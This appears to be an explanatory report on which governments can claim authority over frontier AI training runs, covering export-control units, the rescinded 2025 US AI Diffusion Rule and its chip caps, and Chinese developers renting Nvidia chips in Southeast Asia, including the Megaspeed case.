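# Who decides where frontier AI is trained when no treaty does

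## Who can claim authority over a training run

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. It runs on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the result is a file of numbers, the model's weights, which the developer can copy to any data centre. No treaty settles where such runs may take place or who may control them, so states act alone, each relying on its own view of how far its law extends. The United States licenses exports of the chips, several Asian and Gulf governments compete for the data centres, and the European Union regulates models sold to Europeans.

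Those views conflict because a single training run can involve half a dozen countries. The host state is where the data centre stands. A supplier state controls the chips or the technology for making them. A home state is where the developer or the data-centre company has its headquarters, and a market state is where people buy or use the finished model. Disputes arise when different states hold these positions, but the United States often holds all four, which leaves little to argue about.

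### What a run needs

*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) lists the inputs to AI as data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms travel over a network, but compute is physical. It requires chips, a building that can cool them, a great deal of electricity and a crew to keep the machines running, and a government can locate all of these.

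OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025. By December it was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, or more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). *The Compute Coalition* also models the finances of a smaller, 100-megawatt site in ten countries. Computing equipment makes up most of the capital cost and sells for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little difference, but delays are expensive. A year's delay costs the American version of the site $543 million out of a life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion, while a doubling of its electricity price costs $441 million. Getting from approval to running chips takes about twenty-two months in the United Arab Emirates, before any delay from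 the war in Iran, and twenty-four in the United States.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call these conclusions tentative, and 100 megawatts is no longer the scale of a frontier run. Still, the model suggests that a host state's bargaining power comes from delivering a permit and a grid connection quickly. The value of getting both a year early is hard to match with a subsidy.

Training also tolerates distance better than inference, which means running the finished model for its users. Training chips exchange data constantly, so they have to sit close together or share very fast links, but no user is waiting for a reply. The developer can load the data beforehand, engineers can manage the run from another continent, and only the weights have to come back. When customers use the model, each request has to travel to the data center and back, and some customers' data may not legally leave their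 country. How much the delay matters depends on the use, since a quarter of a second matters in a spoken conversation but hardly at all to someone waiting for a long report. Apart from its need for power, chips and permission, training is less tied to a particular place than any other part of the business.

### Where the computing power is

Most of it is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from a research institute, gives the US 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 and China about 10%, counting the chips that China makes itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share in 2025 at around 75% and the European Union's at less than 5%. The Chinese figure is probably the softest of these. By Epoch AI's estimate, smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent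 is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2023, which Epoch AI calculates from each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations.)

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) took a census of six large cloud companies in October 2023 and found 101 cloud regions, or clusters of data centres, that offered AI chips. China had 27 and the United States 22, but eight of the nine regions with the H100, then the best chip for training, were American, and the ninth was Dutch. Most other countries had older chips, better suited to running models than to training them. The Emirates, which top Carnegie's ranking of places to build today, had no AI chips on offer. The census is three years old and left out private clusters and Google's own chips, but it is still a good warning against judging a country's training capacity by its number of data centres.

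Location is also a poor guide to who uses the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes this limit in its own country rankings, since customers can use many of the systems remotely through cloud services. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, wherever the chips are located. Yet most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Nearly all of the world's AI computing power depends on chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

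*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a data centre's location from its operator's nationality. It uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, which is likely an underestimate. A government that pays for a national data centre to escape foreign control may therefore still have an American company operating it.

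These numbers are rough because investment stands in for computing power and data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects. The researchers also could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, some of which may be American-run too.

### FLOP and TPP

Governments that want to regulate large training runs use two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and regulators count the total over a whole run, for example 10^26 FLOP. Total processing performance, or TPP, is the US export-control measure of a chip's power, calculated as its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A FLOP total measures work done, like kilometres driven, whereas TPP measures a machine's capacity, like horsepower. Even specialists can confuse a total with a rate, as Bernabei and colleagues do when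 they describe the EU's threshold, a total of 10^25 FLOP, as operations per second.

Take the server version of the H100. Nvidia rates it at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

With 16-bit numbers the chip performs half as many operations, about 989 trillion, but 989 × 16 gives the same result, which is why the operations are multiplied by bit length. A chip table in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) lists 15.8 thousand for the H200, which has the same computing power and more memory. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the US rule of November 2026 on rented chips sets its licensing threshold at 12 million TPP. Dividing that by 15,800 gives about 760 chips, the same number as in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

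How much training could 760 chips do? Assume 16-bit arithmetic and that the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed, since they spend much of their time waiting for data:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 2.9 million chip-days

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years on 760 chips, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take a little over one year. With 20,000 chips, the 10^26 run would finish in just under five months. A limit on total processing performance (TPP) therefore restrains a run only if the developer is unwilling to wait, which is fairly likely in a field that moves this fast.

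### Four grounds for a claim

Other states rarely dispute a claim to authority based on territory. A government may regulate what happens on its soil, including in data centres, whoever owns them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues see this as an opportunity for states that have no developers of their own and no market big enough to bargain with. If these states host the chips, they can at least set conditions for access to them.

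Nationality lets a state regulate its own people and companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China already rely on nationality, among other grounds, to make their companies hand over data stored in other countries. They argue that states could regulate AI in the same way through data-centre operators, which would keep records of who trains what and cut off customers who break the rules. But a run may involve several companies, and the developer, the operator and the owner of the chips can each have a different home state.

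The third ground is market effects. A state may claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, which lawyers usually treat as an extension of territorial authority. The EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on anyone who places a large model on the European market, hardly needs this extension because the sale happens in Europe. A state would rely much more on effects if it wanted to regulate a foreign training run before anybody sold the model, on the theory that the model might one day do damage across borders.

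The fourth ground is the origin of the chips. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States extends export controls to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Since 17 November 2023, the rule has required a licence to send a controlled chip to a company anywhere in the world if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Of the four grounds, this one has the weakest support in international law. When the United States tried in 1982 to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology, the European Communities protested that goods and technology have no nationality. An American lawyer might answer that buyers accept the conditions when they buy, and that every state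 may protect its own security. The dispute never reached a definitive ruling. To the extent that the controls work, they work because nobody else sells a comparable chip in comparable numbers.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

All four grounds concern the power to make a rule, which Richardson and colleagues distinguish from the power to enforce it. Several governments can claim authority over the same data centre, but whether a claim gives a government control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states.

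The classic statement of the distinction comes from the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish steamer *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas in the Aegean, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and tried and convicted him. France and Turkey took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to show a rule of international law permitting the trial, and Turkey replied that France had to show a rule forbidding it.

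In *The Case of the SS “Lotus”* (1927), the judges divided six to six, and the president's casting vote decided for Turkey. The majority held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a specific rule permits it, but may, on its own territory, judge acts that took place abroad unless a specific rule prohibits it. The majority also had a narrower reason, since the deaths occurred on a Turkish ship, which it treated much like Turkish soil. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* rejected the second principle altogether, concluding from the independence of states that no national law can bind anyone outside the national territory.

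The Lotus judgment's rule on enforcement is still the law a century later, and hardly anyone contests it. Its rule on lawmaking has held up less well. Treaties reversed the specific result, and only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state may now prosecute an officer after a collision on the high seas. Most lawyers also think the burden is now on a state that regulates conduct abroad to show a genuine connection with it, such as territory, nationality or effects. In 2002 three judges of the International Court of Justice described the judgment's permissive passage as the high-water mark of an era that had largely passed. The presumption of freedom survives better for what a state does at home. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the same court observed that the use of a particular weapon is unlawful because a rule prohibits it, not because no rule authorises it. By analogy, a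 host state needs nobody's permission for a training run on its own soil.

When two states both have a genuine connection to a training run and want opposite things, international law has no settled ranking of their grounds for authority. It relies instead on comity, the practice of giving weight to another state's laws and interests when one's own law could reach into its affairs. In 1895 the US Supreme Court described comity as more than mere courtesy but less than a strict obligation, and in 2004 it said that judges should read ambiguous statutes in a way that avoids unreasonable interference with other nations' authority. Under comity, an American official drafting a rule for data centres in Malaysia ought to ask how strong the American interest is, what Malaysia already does about the problem, and whether a company could obey both governments at once. The official is not required to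 act on the answers, and judges have little room to soften a clear statute.

### One run, six governments

Suppose a Singapore company runs a data centre in Malaysia with 20,000 H100 chips, which Nvidia designed in the United States and TSMC made in Taiwan. The chips draw 14 megawatts and the whole site perhaps twice that. A Chinese developer rents all the chips remotely, completes a training run of 10^26 FLOP in just under five months and sells the model in Europe.

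| Government | Ground | What it can demand | What it can enforce alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Origin of the chips | A licence for the supply of the chips and for their use by the developer | Penalties on Nvidia, an end to further supplies |
| Taiwan | Territory (the factory) | A licence for exports from the island | A stop at the factory or the port, before the chips leave |
| Malaysia | Territory (the data centre) | Permits, disclosure, inspection, an end to the run | All of these, on the spot |
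| Singapore | Nationality of the operator | Records, checks on customers, refusal of a customer | Fines and prosecution at headquarters |
| China | Nationality of the developer | Reports on the run, changes to it, its abandonment | Pressure on the developer's staff, money and licences in China |
| European Union | Sale in its market | Safety and documentation duties for the model | Fines, removal of the model from the market |

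The American claim is the newest and reaches furthest, but it is the hardest to enforce inside the building. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites that guidance and describes the November rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, for which BIS had earlier sought a new statute. In the example, the Chinese developer has access to about 316 million TPP, twenty-six times the threshold, so the rule plainly applies. But American inspectors cannot enter the hall without Malaysia's consent. The US government can block the operator's next purchase, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access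 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that it has also threatened import restrictions and trade blacklisting where countries tolerate evasion. A five-month run could finish before any of these measures had an effect.

Malaysia could stop the run immediately, by cutting the power if necessary, but it is less clear whether it has a rule to apply. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Introduces New Export Control Directive for Advanced AI Chips* summarises a July 2025 directive covering the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips, under a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In the example, however, the chips stay in Malaysia and only the results of their work leave. The Vanguard USA reports that in November 2026 the trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The government would then at least know that the site exists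 and roughly how big it is.

Singapore has shown how a home state can act without adopting another country's export rules. In March 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to China, after servers shipped from the United States to Singapore ended up in Malaysia (Fortune, 2025). Fraud is an offence under Singapore's law, so the prosecutors did not need to treat an American export control as binding there. Fraud charges might not work against the operator in the example, which has told no lies if it openly rents to a Chinese customer.

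China could order its developer to train at home, but it has little reason to. Fortune quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that Beijing requires Chinese firms to follow local law and opposes coercing other countries into limiting their cooperation with China. Under that stated position, the developer needs only permission from Malaysia, the host country.

The European Union is the last to gain leverage, because its leverage depends on the developer wanting European customers and takes effect after the training run has finished. By then the weights exist, and the developer can serve them from somewhere else. If the developer stays out of Europe, the Union has no obvious claim.

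If the operator were American instead of Singaporean, Washington's position would be much stronger, because it would no longer depend on the disputed idea that American law follows a chip abroad. It could order the operator to hand over its customer records and disconnect the developer, and it could prosecute executives within US borders if they refused. Malaysia would still control the site and the electricity, but the operator would have to obey both governments. If Malaysia ordered it to keep serving the developer, international law would offer only comity to settle which government should give way.

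## The 2025 US plan to cap chips country by country

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, is the most direct attempt so far by one state to set the world distribution of training capacity by law. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office. Earlier US controls had tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China and some other countries. The new rule required a licence to send such chips anywhere in the world and limited how many most countries could have. Its legal basis was the origin of the chips, so BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule to cover chips bound for any destination.

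Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, so there is no evidence of how the caps would have worked in practice.

### Three groups of countries

The first group was the United States and eighteen allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had acted to prevent chips from being passed to forbidden users, and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies there could generally keep buying chips without a licence if they certified what they would and would not do with them.

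The strictest limits applied to Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. BIS left the existing near-ban on exports to them unchanged.

Every other country fell into the middle group, including Israel, Switzerland, India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and seventeen of the European Union's twenty-seven members, Poland among them. The rules took account of where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was. An Emirati company with a data centre in France would still have needed a licence for its chips, while a French company there would not.

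### The caps, counted in H100s

BIS wrote the limits for the middle group in TPP. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so the basic cap for one country works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same figure. The same division converts the other limits:

| Limit | TPP | H100s, roughly |
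|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year, no licence needed | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Middle-group country, whole period 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same country, if its government gives security assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
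| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

BIS would normally approve licences up to the country cap and would refuse them above it. The cap applied to the stock of installed chips, so a chip that broke or left the country would have freed up room for another. But a newer chip with twice the performance would have used up twice as much of the cap.

The cap of 50,000 H100s per country allowed a training run that was very large by the standards of January 2025. On the assumptions used earlier, that many chips in one cluster would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little under two months. But the cap stayed fixed for three years while frontier clusters grew. By the end of the first year, OpenAI's site in Abilene alone had about twice as many chips, of a newer and faster type.

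The cap was also looser than it looks, because a data-centre company based in any unrestricted country could apply to become a "national validated end user". An approved company's chips did not count against the host country's cap, and the company received its own allowance in each country (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). BIS set these allowances about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, so two of them together could have brought in the equivalent of 640,000 H100s by 2027.

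In return, operators had to accept extensive US supervision. The conditions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included an agreement between the operator's government and the US government, an annual outside security audit, and chip counts for each facility twice a year. They also banned windows in the server areas and required operators to stop depending on advanced chips from companies based in restricted countries. The low country cap gave companies a reason to accept these conditions, and BIS acknowledged that it intended this.

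These conditions also included the rule's clearest limit on where training could happen. Approved operators needed permission from BIS to train a closed model above 10^26 FLOP in a middle-group country, or to rent out chips for such a run to a company based in one of those countries. They could still use their large chip allowances there to run finished models and train smaller ones.

### A cloud company with 100,000 chips

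Companies based in the first group could apply for a wider status, "universal validated end user", which let them build data centres anywhere outside the restricted countries under a single authorisation. Companies with this status could have at most 25% of their total AI computing power in the middle group, and at most 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

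Suppose a US cloud company owns 100,000 H100s. It could place:

- at most 7,000 in any single middle-group country, such as Malaysia;
- at most 25,000 in all middle-group countries together, which would take at least four countries;
- at most 50,000 outside the United States, including those in allied countries.

If the company wanted 50,000 chips in Malaysia, it would need to own about 714,000 worldwide (50,000 ÷ 0.07) and keep at least 357,000 of them in the United States. The limits let a company build in Malaysia, but the number of chips it could put there depended on how fast it could find land and electricity in places like Texas.

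A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly fourteen months on 7,000 H100s, and the conditions on approved operators would have forbidden it there anyway.

### Closed models above 10^26 FLOP

Limits on chips would achieve little if a developer could train a model in Texas and then copy it to a server anywhere. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers have not published the weights. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) says these would have been the first export controls on model weights.

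The control on model weights applied to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning but not data preparation. It exempted published weights because BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because people could use the open model instead of stealing the closed one. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

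BIS's main argument was that stolen weights, unlike a stolen chip, can be copied without limit, and nobody can get them back. Whoever holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily. BIS did not restrict using a model over the internet, because that gives the customer no copy. A Brazilian hospital could have kept sending questions to an American model, but a Brazilian company would have had little chance of getting a licence to hold the weights. A company based in the first group could have kept them in its own data centre in Brazil if it met the security requirements.

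The published text is inconsistent about how BIS would have handled licence applications. One passage applies a presumption of denial to every application involving such weights, but another on the next page sets a presumption of approval for allied destinations.

The control also covered models that no American had worked on. If a Singapore company had trained a closed model of this size in Singapore on Nvidia chips, US law would have treated the weights as a controlled item because controlled chips had produced them. This went further than the US claim in the 1982 pipeline dispute, which covered equipment but not what the equipment produced.

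Renting chips elsewhere would not have helped the Singapore company much. Buyers in allied countries who used the licence exemption had to certify that they would not rent companies based outside the first group enough computing power for such a run. A cloud provider in the United States could train the model, but it was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to transfer the weights to its own country.

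### Why the authors wanted it

BIS gave several reasons for the rule, and they support different parts of it. The first was diversion, since Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. A worldwide licence requirement would have shown the US government where large shipments went and who used them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* likewise describes the rule as part of an effort to close off China's access to advanced computing, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimates suggest that the problem was real. The risk of diversion is a reason to require licences, inspections and records, but it doesn't explain why Poland should be limited to 50,000 chips even if all of them are kept under guard.

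The caps make more sense as a way to keep frontier AI in few places. BIS argued that exporting the most advanced models, or the means to make them, adds some risk of theft even when the buyer is a trusted company in an allied country. It also wanted each generation of models to spread in stages, to allow time to study the risks and develop safeguards. The White House wrote of "keeping frontier training at home", and Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes one aim as keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

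The rule also served industrial policy. BIS treated American leadership in AI as a matter of national security in its own right, and the White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". This created a tension within the rule, because making other countries depend on American chips requires selling them chips, while the caps limited those sales. BIS conceded that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead, which helps explain why it let them place up to half of their capacity there.

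### Why others objected

Many of the excluded governments objected to their rank. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits because EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The rule would have divided the EU's single market by letting Germany buy freely while capping Poland's purchases. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the rule also gave every middle-group country the same cap. India, with more than a billion people, would have had the same basic allowance as Malta.

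The rule's defenders could answer that governments were able to double their caps, that approved operators fell outside them, and that, according to the White House, the overwhelming majority of orders were too small to need a licence. This is a fair reply about quantity, though the number of orders is a poor guide to the number of chips when a few customers buy them by the tens of thousands. It doesn't explain why Poland, a NATO member, ranks below New Zealand.

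In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, asked BIS to "rethink" the rule, saying it was so complicated and far-reaching that it would damage the industry's competitiveness, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule was clearly complicated, but it is less certain that it would have reduced sales, at least in the short run, because while chips are scarce a manufacturer barred from selling to a buyer in Malaysia can find another in Texas. Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, Mondaq reports.

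Nvidia and its competitor AMD also argued that the restrictions could push countries towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not necessarily rely on American AI. One could reply that China had little to offer these countries. Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reported in May 2025 that users had complained about the connections between Huawei's AI chips, and that some Huawei employees had raised concerns about the company's software.

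That reply is convincing for 2025, but Smith's point was about reliability. A government planning a national data centre has to think about the chips it will need in ten years, but BIS had published its caps only through 2027. It might reasonably pay for a second supplier, even an inferior one, as insurance. The caps could have slowed the spread of training capacity for a few years and still helped Huawei in the long run. Because the caps never operated, nobody can say how large either effect would have been.

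### From non-enforcement to repeal

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, saying the requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The administration planned to negotiate access to chips country by country instead, and new deals in the Gulf followed within hours.

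The rule nevertheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, because a press release does not repeal a regulation. In Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025), one speaker wondered how an exporter would later prove that a notice on a website had excused it from a published rule. She called this "a really scary place to be", since officials were also promising tougher enforcement and considering a longer time limit for bringing cases.

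In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, whether the press release was a rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet a final act that Congress could review. But it found that the order not to enforce was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress, and that BIS had not submitted it.

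BIS sent a draft regulation to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An earlier official agenda had referred to rescinding only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule. The draft still treated buyers differently depending on how many chips they wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have qualified for quick approval. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would probably have needed negotiations between governments and would have had to invest in American data centres.

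BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule through an interim final rule that it released on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS wrote in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as quoted by The Vanguard USA. The repeal removed the country caps, the location shares and the control on weights, and BIS turned instead to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

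## Chinese developers renting chips in Southeast Asia

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia. The United States began blocking sales to China in October 2022 and a year later extended the block to Chinese-owned companies abroad. A data-centre company based in Singapore or Malaysia could still buy the same chips without a licence. The Diffusion Rule would have ended that, and the decision not to enforce it let the region add many more data centres that Chinese companies could rent, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. The United States later allowed some direct sales to China again, under a policy that covered Nvidia's H200 but not its newest models.

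### Why renting was lawful and importing was not

US export rules apply when someone ships a controlled item to another country or hands it to another party there. Suppose Alibaba wants 1,000 H100s in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. If it buys them for its own data centre, the seller needs a US licence, because Alibaba is headquartered in China. If a Malaysian company buys the chips and Alibaba rents time on them, the only export is the sale to the Malaysian company, which needed no licence. Alibaba sends data and receives a trained model over the network, but the chips stay in place and keep the same owner. Lawyers had good grounds for calling this legal, because BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to its customers.

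US law also contains end-use controls, which depend on what an item will be used for, whatever its destination, so helping a customer known to be working on weapons of mass destruction could still be illegal. According to Head Topics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts*, the 2023 rules were also meant to stop shipments of chips that somebody else had acquired on a Chinese company's behalf. A data-centre company that buys chips and then looks for customers takes fairly little legal risk, but if it buys them because a Chinese customer has already ordered and paid for them, it is much harder to say who the real buyer is.

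A deal in Japan shows how large such rentals became. Tencent reportedly reserved three years' use of most of 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Their Japanese owner, Datasection, could cancel if US rules changed. Datasection said that Nvidia and the US Commerce Department had approved its use of the chips, according to *Японское неооблако Datasection*, an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews that drew on Financial Times reporting.

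### The evidence for training

Chinese technology companies also have ordinary customers in Southeast Asia. Alibaba's cloud division announced its third Malaysian data centre in July 2025, and TikTok, which ByteDance owns, pledged $8.8 billion over five years for data centres and other infrastructure in Thailand, according to CNA's *Ctrl-Alt-Pivot?*. The analysts CNA interviewed thought these companies came more for the region's market than because of geopolitical pressure. Such investments are weak evidence that Chinese companies are training frontier models there.

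The evidence for training itself comes mostly from newspaper reports with unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. The Wall Street Journal described a smaller case in more detail that month. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat owned the chips and had paid about $100 million for them, in 32 racks of 72. If a Blackwell chip does two and a half times the work of an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take INF Tech more than sixteen months, so the cluster was useful but below frontier scale.

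### Megaspeed's chips and Alibaba's money

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, holds the largest contracts on record. It began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov's summary of a New York Times investigation. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

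Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in controlled Nvidia hardware. Some of the largest involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* lists a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing computing services agreement, which suggests Apex was renting the systems.

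Both entries imply a price of about $3.45 million per system, not far above what Indosat paid for a rack of 72 chips. If Apex's systems were racks of the same kind, the order for 440 would cover about 31,700 chips. In a single cluster, that many chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in five or six weeks. But the chip count is a guess based on price, and the 440 systems may have been in several countries, since other entries concern projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

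Reuters could not tell from the records who ultimately used the computing power, whether anyone in China had remote access to it, or whether any hardware went to China. Corporate filings show a financial link between the companies. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026).

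The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. YTL's power company dismissed reports that its sites had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers as "completely untrue" and said it supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Neither denial rules out that Alibaba used the chips over a network, which would not have required moving them.

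Legally, who controls Megaspeed matters more than how its chips are used. If its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, its purchases of controlled chips would have needed a licence from November 2023, and the case for lawful renting would fail at the purchase stage. On paper, the parent is Swiftdata, a Singapore company. Singapore's home affairs ministry described Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who used to run Megaspeed, as one of the company's "key controllers", according to iTnews' *Singapore says US offered limited help in its probe*. But that does not show where Megaspeed's parent has its headquarters, and no government has publicly shown that the company had a Chinese parent at the time of the purchases.

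A second theory is that Alibaba was the real buyer. Culper Research, a US short-seller that stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's purchases through Apex. The deposits and pledged equipment are consistent with that theory, but a large customer might also pay in advance for scarce capacity and want some protection for its money.

The United States blacklisted both companies on 23 November 2026, citing a risk of diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and blacklisting is an administrative decision that requires no trial. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* also cites reports of a US criminal investigation and of restricted chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed. If prosecutors could prove that the company sent chips there, they would have a smuggling case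 whether or not renting in Malaysia was legal.

### Singapore

Singapore is involved in this trade mainly as a home state, whose companies sign contracts for machines located elsewhere. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter of 2024, but less than 1% of the revenue came from goods physically delivered there, according to Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry in *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). Singapore's economy depends partly on its role as a headquarters and shipping hub, and its government and companies need advanced chips, so it has reason to avoid both a reputation for evasion and a quarrel with the United States.

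Singapore's ministers say it enforces export controls that many states have agreed on, but has no legal duty to enforce those of a single country. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that 200 countries could each issue their own. He also said that Singapore would not let companies use its good name to deceive others, and that he wanted "to say the same thing in Beijing and Washington".

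The duty this places on companies is less clear. In the Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, said companies must "take into account" foreign controls that apply to them. He used much stronger language in answer to a follow-up question, saying they were expected to abide by such controls.

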